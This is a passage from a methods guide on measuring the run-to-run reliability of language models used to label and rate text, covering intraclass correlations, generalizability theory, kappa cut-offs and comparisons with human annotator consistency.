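Earlier findings can also supply a margin. *Validating genuine changes in heartbeat-evoked potentials using pseudotrials and surrogate procedures*, a study of brain signals, took the lowest confidence limit from a meta-analysis of related effects, on the reasoning that anything smaller than all the known effects is too small to matter. A labelling project could similarly base its margin on the gap between trained human coders. If two careful coders typically differ by 2 percentage points in the share of replies they call condescending,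 a difference of 1 point between runs is smaller than the disagreement the field already accepts.

Sometimes there are no substantive grounds for choosing a margin. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* compared surveys from 43 countries, found no such grounds and used a conventional small effect of 0.10 standard deviations instead. The study explains this choice, and readers can disagree with it. For a yes/no label with a rate near 36%, 0.10 standard deviations is almost 5 percentage points, which would be far too generous for many projects.

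A rule based on statistical power is the least suitable for comparing runs. *The organizational principles of de-differentiated topographic maps in somatosensory cortex* sets its margin at the effect that a study would have a 33% chance of detecting. If a researcher applied this rule to their own two runs, the margin would shrink as the sample grew, from about 1.7 points for the running example to 0.07 points for the table of 100,000. The larger study would then fail for a difference too small for the smaller one to detect, which is the problem the margin was supposed to solve.

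Equivalence, like agreement, needs to be checked within each group that the study compares. An overall shift of 0.3 percentage points across 100,000 replies is a net gain of 300 "yes" labels. If all 300 were among 5,000 replies to complaints, the rate in that group would have risen by 6 points.

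## Rating scales: how much variation comes from runs, prompts and models

A score from 1 to 7 can change by a little or a lot on a rerun, while a yes/no label either changes or stays the same. The analyst can therefore express the disagreement between scores as a variance and divide it among runs, prompts and models.

### A linear mixed model for scores

In the earlier example, three runs rated 100 customer-support replies for condescension from 1 to 7. Let $y_{ir}$ be the score of reply $i$ in run $r$. The linear mixed model is

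$$y_{ir} = \mu + u_i + v_r + e_{ir}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is how far reply $i$ typically lies above or below it, and $v_r$ is how much higher or lower the scores are across all replies in run $r$. The residual $e_{ir}$ is whatever remains, such as an unusually low score for reply 17 in run 2. The variances of these three terms, $\sigma^2_{item}$, $\sigma^2_{run}$ and $\sigma^2_{res}$, are the variance components.

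When every run has scored every reply, the components follow from simple averages. Say the residual variance is 0.5 and the replies' three-run averages have a variance of 1.67. Each of those averages still contains 0.5/3, or 0.17, of residual noise, which leaves 1.5 for real differences between replies. The runs averaged 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, a variance of 0.01. Noise accounts for 0.5/100, or 0.005, of that, so the run component is also 0.005. In R, `lmer` estimates all three and copes with missing scores:

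```r
library(lme4)
m <- lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | run), data = d)
print(VarCorr(m), comp = "Variance")
```

Two scores of the same reply from different runs have only $\mu$ and $u_i$ in common, so their covariance is $\sigma^2_{item}$. Each score's own variance is the sum of the three components. Dividing one by the other gives the correlation between the two scores, which is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

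$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{item}}{\sigma^2_{item} + \sigma^2_{run} + \sigma^2_{res}} = \frac{1.5}{2.005} = 0.75$$

This version of the ICC measures *absolute agreement*, so it falls when one run scores everything higher than the others. An ICC for *consistency* ignores such shifts because it leaves $\sigma^2_{run}$ out of the denominator. In the example the two are practically equal. If a model update had added a full point to every score in run 3, the run component would be 0.44 and absolute agreement would fall to 0.62, while consistency would stay at 0.75. Consistency is enough for correlating the scores from one run with, say, staff experience, but reporting the average score or counting the replies that score 5 or more requires absolute agreement.

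Papers often identify these versions by number. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement for a single score, and ICC(3,1) measures consistency for a single score. ICC(1,1) comes from a model without a run term, so any shift between runs ends up in the residual. It suits repeated runs of an unchanged model because the numbering of the runs is arbitrary. A $k$ in place of the final 1 means the figure describes an average of $k$ runs, which can differ greatly from the figure for a single run.

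### One run or the average of several

Averaging $k$ runs leaves the differences between replies intact and divides the noise by $k$. If $\rho$ is the ICC of a single run, the ICC of the average is therefore $\rho/(\rho + (1-\rho)/k)$, which simplifies to the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.75$, the average of three runs reaches 0.90.

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) provides real figures for both versions. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each scored 18 simulated counselling sessions three times, rating five aspects of the counsellor's work from 1 to 5. One aspect was "softening sustain talk", which means responding well when a client argues against changing.

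| | ICC, one run | ICC, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, partnership | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5, overall quality | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, softening sustain talk | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The formula reproduces the right-hand column from the middle one. By the same formula, the scores in the bottom row would need about 19 runs to reach 0.90.

An averaged ICC is valid only for the number of ratings that went into the score. Fifteen counselling experts also rated the sessions. On four of the five aspects, the ICC was 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert and 0.79 to 0.84 for the average. Kiuchi and colleagues point out that the averaged ICC assumes 15 ratings per session, but each session received only eight to ten. With nine ratings, the averaged ICC would be about 0.69 to 0.76.

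Averaging over runs also does not remove a model's systematic tendencies. All four models scored overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and more runs would only have made the estimate of that gap more precise. Extra runs also add little to the effective sample size, because they cover the same sessions.

### A high ICC with few identical scores

With a residual variance of 0.5, two runs would give the same score to only about 40% of the condescension replies, if the noise roughly follows a bell curve. Most of the others would differ by one point. The ICC of 0.75 is therefore not the share of scores that match.

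In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026), four models scored 122 short patient summaries written by medical students on six criteria, two from 0 to 1 and four from 0 to 2. Each model ran five times at temperature zero with each of four prompting styles. The ICC was at least 0.88 in all 16 combinations of model and prompting style, but Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.32 to 1.00.

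Much of the gap comes from averaging, since the ICCs describe the mean of five runs and kappa describes single runs. Reversing the Spearman–Brown formula gives the ICC for one run:

| Model and prompt | ICC, average of five runs | ICC, one run (calculated) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, instructions only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
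| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B, instructions only | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

For Mistral 7B, a small open model, averaging explains about half of the gap. The rest probably arises because kappa counts a 1 instead of a 2 as a complete disagreement, while the ICC penalises it less than a 0 instead of a 2.

Stadler and colleagues also suggest that the models' scales may be anchored differently from the experts' scale. That cannot explain the gap, because both figures compare a model only with itself, so a constant offset from the experts would change neither. Whether 0.88 or 0.59 is the relevant figure depends on the planned use. If a teaching system scores each summary once, the reliability of a single run applies.

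### A low ICC with nearly identical scores

The ICC compares noise with the differences between items, so it falls when the items hardly differ, even if scores barely change between runs. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots six general questions, three times each, about a ten-year-old's risk of obesity, on topics such as diet and sleep. Physicians scored every answer from 0 to 5, one point for each criterion it met, so the scores measure the quality of the answers and are not ratings by the models.

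The ICC(2,1) ranged from 0.43 for Gemini to −0.40 for DeepSeek. The column for repeated answers below is a calculation from the published averages and standard deviations:

| | Lowest and highest average for a question | Standard deviation between repeated answers | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.00 and 2.33 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| ChatGPT | 2.00 and 2.33 | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek | 2.00 and 2.33 | 0.62 | −0.40 |

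Of ChatGPT's 18 answers, sixteen scored 2 and two scored 3. It was more repeatable than Gemini, but its ICC was negative because its answers to all six questions were about equally good. Gemini had the highest ICC largely because it did much worse on the question about exercise than on some of the others.

An estimated share of variance can be negative, even though the true share cannot. DeepSeek's repeated answers had a variance of about 0.39, so noise alone should have given the six question averages a variance of about 0.13, but their actual variance was 0.02. Subtracting the noise leaves −0.11 for the differences between questions, so their estimated share is −0.11/(−0.11 + 0.39), or about −0.40. A negative estimate means that the differences between questions are too small to measure, and `lmer` would report the share as zero.

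Wang and colleagues recognise that DeepSeek's uniform averages made its ICC unstable, but they still conclude from the seven ICCs that reproducibility was limited overall, which is misleading for ChatGPT. Six questions would also be too few to estimate an ICC precisely, even if the answers had varied more.

The same effect probably explains the 0.33 for Claude Opus 4.8 in the counselling study. The simulated clients showed little resistance, and the model scored "softening sustain talk" at 4 in all 18 ratings of one group of sessions. The remedy is to report the standard deviation between repeated scores beside the ICC, because the standard deviation is in scale points and does not depend on how varied the items are. For the condescension ratings, it is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.7 points.

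### Repeated-measures ANOVA

Many researchers analyze scores with the older *repeated-measures analysis of variance*. Like the mixed model, it splits the variation among items, runs and a residual, but it tests only whether the runs' averages differ. In the condescension example, F was 2. If every score in run 3 had been a point higher, F would have been about 89. With complete data, a linear mixed model with run as a fixed effect normally gives the same F. The older method usually drops any item that is missing a score from one run.

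Like the run test for yes/no labels, the F-test misses changes that cancel out. Sammour, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in Construction Safety*, avoided relying on it alone. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o 385 multiple-choice questions from safety exams. To check whether average accuracy stayed the same over five attempts, they used a repeated-measures ANOVA. To check whether the answers themselves stayed the same, they calculated the *entropy* of the five answers to each question:

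$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $k$. Five identical answers have an entropy of 0, four A's and one B have 0.72, and five different answers have 2.32. Like the flip rate, it catches changes that leave the average untouched.

### Short scales

A linear model assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 6 to 7, and that the noise is equally large everywhere on the scale. These assumptions are often tolerable for a seven-point scale with most scores near the middle, but poor for a three-point scale or when scores pile up at one end. In the counselling study, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave one group of sessions the top score for overall quality in all 18 ratings. Its repeated scores showed no variation, but that may only be because the scale had no higher scores.

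The cumulative logit regression described earlier for ordered labels avoids these assumptions. It treats each score as a band on a hidden continuous scale and estimates where the bands begin and end. With random intercepts for items and runs, it also yields variance components:

```r
library(ordinal)
d$rating <- factor(d$score, ordered = TRUE)
o <- clmm(rating ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | run), data = d)
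```

Its ICC is the item variance divided by the sum of the item variance, the run variance and 3.29. As with yes/no labels, this ICC is usually higher than the correlation between the scores themselves, so the two should not appear in the same column of a table.

An ordinal model is harder to fit and explain than a linear one, so a reasonable compromise is to report the linear components and use the ordinal model as a check. Kiuchi and colleagues did this for their experts' ratings, and the ordinal results were mostly in the same direction as the linear ones.

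### Adding prompts and models

So far every run has used one prompt and one model. Rewording the prompt or using another model would have changed the scores. *Generalizability theory*, which language testers have long used to study human raters, extends the mixed model to cover such choices. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies it to language models.

The tutorial's data are simulated. Three imaginary models score 120 requests by learners of English for how appropriate they are, from 0 to 5. Each model uses four wordings of the same instructions and runs five times with each, which gives 7,200 scores. The regression has a random intercept for every source and every combination of sources:

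```r
g <- lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | model) +
            (1 | item:prompt) + (1 | item:model) + (1 | prompt:model) +
            (1 | item:prompt:model), data = d)
```

These are the estimated components:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between requests | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Models disagree about which requests are better | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Repeated runs and unexplained variation | 0.108 | 6.7% |
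| Some models are stricter | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Disagreements specific to one model with one prompt | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Some prompts produce lower scores | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Prompts change which requests score better | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Strictness of a prompt depends on the model | 0.009 | 0.5% |

Rerunning one model with one prompt shows only the 0.108 as noise. The disagreements between models and prompts are the same in every run, so they look like real differences between requests. The apparent reliability is (1.089 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.052) divided by the same sum plus 0.108, or 0.93. If those disagreements count as error, the numerator drops to 1.089 and reliability falls to 0.74.

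For an average over $n_p$ prompts, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs of each combination, the *generalizability coefficient* is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{i}}{\sigma^2_{i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ip}}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{im}}{n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ipm}}{n_p n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{res}}{n_p n_m n_r}}$$

where the subscripts $i$, $p$ and $m$ stand for items, prompts and models. It corresponds to an ICC for consistency. The *dependability coefficient* corresponds to absolute agreement and adds the strictness of prompts and models to the denominator.

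| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per request | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Running one setup five times raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78. More runs could not raise it above 0.80, because the number of runs $n_r$ divides only the last term. Running two prompts once on each of two models takes four calls and gives a coefficient of 0.88.

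Whether models count as a source of error depends on what the researcher is claiming. If the claim is only about how these three models judge the requests, disagreements between the models are part of what the scores measure, and the coefficient for four prompts and three models rises from 0.93 to 0.98. Kishore asks researchers to state which claim they are making.

Three models and four prompts are also too few to support strong conclusions about models and prompts in general. The 95% interval for the variance in strictness between models runs from 0.02 to 4.1. Prompts are easy to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten wordings that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the order of the descriptions.

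Kishore also made the simulated models reward long answers more than human raters do. The average over all models and prompts still correlated at 0.88 with the human scores and met the usual thresholds for agreement. The bias only appeared when Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length. The bias also inflated the reliability, because a preference that all the models share counts as a real difference between requests.

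Because Kishore chose the size of each component, the tutorial demonstrates the calculation and cannot show how much real models and prompts disagree.

### Seven models and twelve designs

The tweet experiment by Reiter and colleagues provides real figures, though for yes/no labels. Its 12 designs varied the number of tweets in a prompt, whether the prompt asked for a confidence score, and how it asked for the two labels, offensive language and hate speech. It asked for them either separately or together, with either one first. The definitions and instructions stayed the same. Every combination ran three times at a temperature of 1, which produced about 756,000 labels for each category.

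The median kappa between a model and the majority of human annotators was 0.54, well below the 0.91 between runs and the 0.76 between designs. Every model followed this order:

| Mean kappa | Between runs | Between designs | With human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
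| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Run-to-run consistency was a poor predictor of the other measures. Llama 4 was the most consistent across runs, but four other models agreed with people more. The comparisons between designs use the most common label from three runs, which removes much of the run-to-run noise, so they mainly reflect the designs.

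Reiter and colleagues then calculated the share of tweets that received each label in every run of every combination, 252 estimates per category. For hate speech, the 84 combinations of model and design put the share anywhere from 14.5% to 53.0%, on identical tweets. A mixed model with random effects for model, design and their combination divided this variation. The table adds one source at a time to the uncertainty that comes from having only 3,000 tweets. The variance columns show how many times larger the total has become:

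| Sources included | Offensive: 95% margin, in points | Offensive: variance | Hate speech: 95% margin, in points | Hate speech: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of tweets | ±1.5 | 1 | ±1.7 | 1 |
| + repeated runs | ±1.6 | 1.2 | ±1.8 | 1.2 |
| + task design | ±11.1 | 58 | ±11.4 | 45 |
| + choice of model | ±12.8 | 77 | ±17.7 | 111 |

Repeated runs widened the margin by a tenth of a point. The choice of design and model accounted for nearly all of the 77-fold and 111-fold increases. A researcher who reran one setup and reported an interval of ±1.6 points would be right about that setup, but another researcher with an equally sensible setup could get a result 10 points away.

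The size of these factors depends on the seven models, which Reiter and colleagues did not choose at random. Llama 3.1 8B was very different from the others. Putting six tweets in a prompt lowered its share of offensive labels by 20 points, while no other model's share fell by more than 6. For GPT-5.4, no single design choice moved the share of offensive labels by more than about 2 points or that of hate speech by more than 4. Design choices create much less uncertainty than ±11 points for a model like GPT-5.4, but a researcher has to test whether their model is that stable. The choice of model still matters, since GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech on average and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

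Human annotators also respond to the design. Across five versions of a questionnaire about the same tweets, the share of offensive labels had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the share of hate speech labels had one of 2.7. Across the six model designs without confidence scores, the standard deviations were 4.6 and 5.1 points. This comparison is rough because the human and model versions were not identical. But testing a design on people would not have predicted how the models reacted. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of offensive labels by 6 points among people and raised it by 2.7 points among models.

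Asking the models how confident they were did not solve the problem, and it raised the share of offensive labels by 2.3 percentage points. Their stated confidence matched their agreement with their own other labels much better than their agreement with people. Confidence can still help find unstable items in some models. For GPT-5.4, a tweet whose offensive-language label changed between designs had lower confidence than a tweet with a stable label about 93% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o-mini and 50% by chance.

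Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs on the same items, and more if the study reports an absolute percentage. Comparisons between groups may be safer when every group gets the same design, because a constant shift cancels out. The shift doesn't cancel out if the design affects the groups differently, for example if putting six replies in one prompt changes the labels for complaints more than those for routine questions.

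### Reworded questions

*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* varied the wording of its prompts, which Reiter and colleagues did not do. Seven open models rated "a human" and "an AI system" from 1 to 7, in separate prompts, on eight qualities such as creativity and trustworthiness. Each question had four wordings in English and four in Chinese, and most models answered each one eight times at a temperature of 0.7.

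For a single answer, the median model had an ICC of 0.93, and individual models ranged from 0.53 to 0.96. Averaging a model's repeats raised the median to 0.99, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for eight runs. The gaps between the human's and the AI system's ratings were stable across repeats (a correlation of 0.98) but much less so across wordings (0.53) and between the two languages (0.56).

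Some conclusions therefore depended on the wording. In English, the models rated the human 2.6 points higher than the AI system for emotional perceptiveness, while in Chinese there was almost no gap. Translation may be part of the reason, since the Chinese phrase stressed consideration for others more than sensitivity to emotions. The AI system's advantage in productivity was statistically significant across all four wordings together but not in any one of them. The human's advantage in creativity was significant in three of the four.

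The format of the question also affected the ratings. When the same models rated the human, the AI system and four other things, such as a dog and a calculator, in one prompt, the creativity gap in English practically disappeared, and a clear advantage for the human appeared in moral judgement and trustworthiness. The results changed much less when the researcher ran the same model files three months later on different servers. The average gaps for the eight qualities correlated at 0.98 with the originals.

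The Spearman–Brown formula applies to prompt wordings as well as runs. If the ratings from each pair of wordings correlate at about 0.53, the average rating across four wordings has a reliability of about 0.82, and reaching 0.90 would take eight wordings.

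## How much reliability is enough for subjective judgements

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of runs or wordings that a rating needs to reach a reliability of 0.90, but it doesn't show whether 0.90 is the right target. In the condescension example, kappa between two runs was 0.74, and the researcher still has to decide whether that is enough. Some researchers use a published cut-off. Others compare the model's agreement between runs with the agreement between one person's two sets of labels for the same items, or between labels from several people. Asking how much inconsistency is acceptable for the planned analysis takes more work but is usually more useful.

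### Where the cut-offs come from

The best-known scale for kappa comes from *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). To discuss an example of clinical diagnosis, Landis and Koch called a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary", but later researchers used them as a grading system. A textbook chapter, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, prints them beside another statistician's slightly different version and warns that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used.

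Krippendorff set a stricter standard in his textbook on content analysis. He advises relying on variables with an alpha of at least 0.80, and using those between 0.667 and 0.80 only for tentative conclusions. The two numbers began as a working policy in a 1969 study of violence on television. Krippendorff also wants the standard to depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be, which most papers citing 0.80 leave out.

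The intraclass correlation (ICC) has at least two competing scales, both listed in *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*. On one, 0.60 to 0.74 is "good" and 0.75 or more is "excellent". On the other, by Koo and Li, 0.50 to 0.75 is "moderate", 0.75 to 0.90 is "good", and only values above 0.90 are "excellent". An ICC of 0.70 is good on the first scale but moderate on the second. Koo and Li intended their scale for studies with at least 30 varied items and three raters, and they recommend grading the confidence interval instead of the single estimate. The counselling study, with 18 sessions, and the study of obesity advice, with six questions, both had fewer than the 30 items this scale requires.

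A fixed cut-off also permits very different amounts of flipping, because kappa depends on how common the label is. These are the highest flip rates that still reach each of Krippendorff's cut-offs:

| Share of "yes" labels | Cut-off of 0.80 | Cut-off of 0.667 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| 36% | 9.2% | 15.4% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 6.0% |

None of these scales was designed for repeated runs of one model. Krippendorff's standard tests whether different coders, working separately, would produce the same data. If they would, the labels depend mainly on the texts and instructions rather than on the coder. Two runs of one model share all its tendencies, so their agreement doesn't show this. Medical researchers do use the same bands for a single rater who repeats a measurement, but that rater has to examine the patient again.

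A change of settings can give a language model a kappa of 1 between repeated runs without making its labels more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. With sampling switched off, each model gave each summary the same label on every run. Accuracy against human labels, averaged over the faithful and unfaithful summaries, was slightly lower than in a typical run with sampling (58.4% against 59.1% for Llama 3.1, 69.3% against 69.8% for a DeepSeek-R1 model, and 79.2% against 79.4% for Qwen 3).

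Newer models may also meet the reliability cut-offs more easily without agreeing more with one another. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. A model's repeated answers grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. These measures describe the content, wording and layout of long answers, so they are only weak evidence about labels.

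### People who label the same items twice

If careful people sometimes label the same reply differently the second time, it seems unfair to expect more consistency from a model, but researchers seldom know how often people do this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported how consistently annotators agreed with themselves. Where the interval between labels was clear, most studies had repeated the items in the same session, when people may remember their first answer.

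Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues then asked 16 crowdworkers to label the same items two weeks apart. They used four tasks, with 50 items each on which earlier annotators had disagreed:

| Task | One person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74% | 68% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69% | 64% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 73% | 59% |
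| Does a phrase refer to something? | 81% | 76% |

On average, people repeated their own label 74% of the time. Researchers usually regard the last two tasks as objective, but only the last one had more consistent labels than both of the subjective tasks. These figures are for difficult items, so they would probably be higher for a random sample.

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 people who spoke German and English label 96 ordinary texts from a hate speech collection twice, two to eight weeks apart. The annotators gave the same label 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. The most consistent person repeated 92% of their labels and the least consistent 20%. Showing half the texts in the other language the second time did not make the labels less consistent. Kappa was 0.89 in an earlier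 study of abusive language that used experts under closer supervision. The human benchmark on similar tasks therefore ranges from a kappa of about 0.5 to 0.9, depending on whom the researcher recruits and trains.

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared an expert with three language models on the same task, which was to divide three Sumerian myths into passages and give each passage one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The expert, who had designed the scheme, did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max each did it ten times in fresh sessions. The expert's kappa for the functions was 0.29, 0.20 and 0.17 in the three myths, while the models' ranged from 0.50 to 0.85.

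The expert was much more consistent about where passages began, with kappas of 0.73, 0.66 and 0.47. Many of the changed labels were near misses. In two of the myths, the expert started the same function one step earlier or later than in another reading, about twice as often as expected by chance. Shvets noticed this pattern in the data before designing the test for it, so it needs confirmation with other readers.

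Shvets treats the expert's changes as a record of interpretation, and suggests that very stable labels may be a sign that a model produced an annotation presented as human. One reader is weak evidence for that, and a kappa of 0.89 from supervised experts would look suspicious by the same rule. The model runs also followed one another closely, while the expert's readings were months apart. Spreading out the runs would probably have changed little, since Zhu and Zhang found no difference between same-day and different-day runs. But the longer gap may have changed the expert's view of the myths, and of the functions more than the boundaries.

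Nearly any current model is as consistent as a single person, so this benchmark is very low. It also suits only a model that replaces a single coder. When 22 people label a text, their individual lapses partly cancel out. In the hate speech study, the majority label had a kappa of 0.77 between the two rounds, compared with 0.49 for a single person, so a model that replaces such a panel should match 0.77.

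### Agreement between different people, and what models reach

Agreement between people is the easiest human figure to find because many studies report it. The table compares it with the consistency of models on four subjective tasks. The figures are alphas or kappas.

| Task | One model with itself | People with one another | Models with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two conversations is better | 0.27 to 0.56 | 0.48 | |
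| How safely a chatbot handles suicide risk | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Does a song express high self-esteem? | 0.72 to 0.83 | | 0.61 |
| Does a song's narrator seek recognition? | 0.47 to 0.68 | | 0.42 |

The first row comes from Haldar and Hockenmaier, who had three models each compare pairs of conversations three times, choosing one or declaring a tie. Llama 3.1 had an alpha of 0.27. Qwen 3, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the pairs. When the same models judged the faithfulness of summaries, their alphas were 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. All three are open models from 2024 and 2025, and the best current models would probably do better.

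Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, measured what the second row describes. Four models judged 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. The models rated five aspects of each conversation, from "best practice" to "high potential for harm", and repeated the ratings five times. Three clinicians also rated each conversation. The study's minimum for every key comparison was 0.70. Agreement among the clinicians (0.77) and between the models and the clinicians' majority verdict (0.77 to 0.82) met it.

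In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics*, Smith, Ho and Laux (2026) had five models from 2024 and 2025 label lyrics three times for four psychological qualities. Every model labelled self-esteem most consistently, and seeking recognition was generally the least consistent. A single figure for the whole task would have hidden this difference. The researchers reran most of GPT-4o-mini's third round in 2026 because they had lost the original files, so its kappa combines labels from two dates.

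These studies used different models, settings and scales, so we can't tell from the table why the suicide-risk judges were much more consistent. The instructions may be part of the reason. Bentley and colleagues broke the safety rating into 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, while the lyrics prompt named the four qualities without defining them.

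Agreement between human annotators is an awkward standard for a model's consistency across reruns, partly because it depends on who the annotators are. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators judged whether texts contained stigma, and their Gwet's AC1 (an alternative to kappa) was 0.62. When a new annotator joined in the next round, AC1 fell to 0.22. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of the items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30% and 25%. A researcher who required a model to be as consistent across reruns as the annotators were with each other would have lowered the requirement from 0.62 to 0.22 because of one new annotator.

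More fundamentally, people disagree for reasons that do not affect reruns. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation in labels into four sources, with offensive language as the example. A remark such as "Oh, that's just perfect" may be ambiguous, so that even one annotator wavers. Two annotators may have different but steady standards for what is offensive. One may share the other's standard but regularly miss sarcasm. Anyone may also make a momentary slip. Two runs of one model can differ because of wavering or slips, but not because of the other two sources, since the model has only one standard and, if it regularly misses sarcasm, misses it in both runs. All four sources lower the clinicians' agreement of 0.77, so a model with a rerun alpha of 0.77 would be much noisier than the clinicians' figure suggests.

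Agreement between people is still a useful minimum for agreement between a model's repeated runs. Llama 3.1's repeated labels agreed at 0.27 on conversations where different people's labels agreed at 0.48, so much of its output was noise. Agreement between people also indicates how closely a model can be expected to match them. Qwen 3's labels agreed with people's at 0.43 on the same task, which is poor by Krippendorff's standard but close to the agreement between people.

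### What the later analysis can tolerate

Inconsistent labels make relationships look weaker than they are. Suppose the tendency of a reply to get the label "condescending", measured over an unlimited number of runs, has a correlation of 0.30 with the staff member's workload. The label from a single run adds chance variation that is unrelated to workload, so the correlation that the researcher observes is smaller:

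$$r_{observed} = r_{true} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Here reliability is the correlation between two runs, which for yes/no labels is almost the same as kappa. With a reliability of 0.74, the observed correlation is 0.30 × 0.86, or about 0.26. If workload were also measured with error, the researcher would multiply by the square root of its reliability too. The next table gives the observed correlation and the number of replies needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level:

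| Reliability of the label | Observed correlation | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 90 |
| 0.80 | 0.27 | 107 |
| 0.74 | 0.26 | 116 |
| 0.667 | 0.24 | 129 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 173 |
| 0.27 | 0.16 | 321 |

Reliability has no natural cutoff at 0.80 or 0.667. A study with 1,000 replies could detect the correlation even at a reliability of 0.27, though its estimate would be about half the true size.

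The loss is larger when the label divides items into groups. Suppose replies the model would always call condescending receive customer ratings one point lower than replies it would never call condescending, with the others in between. In a single run with a reliability of 0.74, the gap between the "yes" and "no" replies would be about 0.74 points. The gap is multiplied by the reliability itself, rather than its square root, because some of the replies labelled "yes" in that run are borderline and might be labelled "no" in another.

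Variation between runs tends to shrink a correlation, but it does not bias a percentage. A reply labelled condescending in 60% of runs adds 0.6 to the count on average, so the share of condescending replies in one run is an unbiased estimate of the share over many runs. A company that only wants to compare monthly percentages could work with a kappa of 0.5, as long as the model does not change between months. A kappa of 0.74 would be too low for reprimanding staff over individual replies, since one flagged reply in six loses its flag in the second run. For the correlation with workload, 0.74 is adequate if the report states the likely shrinkage.

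A researcher can also correct the estimate by dividing the observed correlation of 0.26 by 0.86, which gives 0.30. The correction widens the confidence interval by the same factor, so it does not restore the lost precision. It also depends on which reliability the researcher uses. With Kishore's figure of 0.93, which covers reruns alone, a true correlation of 0.30 would be observed as 0.29. With the figure of 0.74, which includes disagreements between prompts and models, it would be observed as 0.26. The lower figure is the right one if the researcher wants conclusions about condescension in general rather than about one model's use of one prompt.

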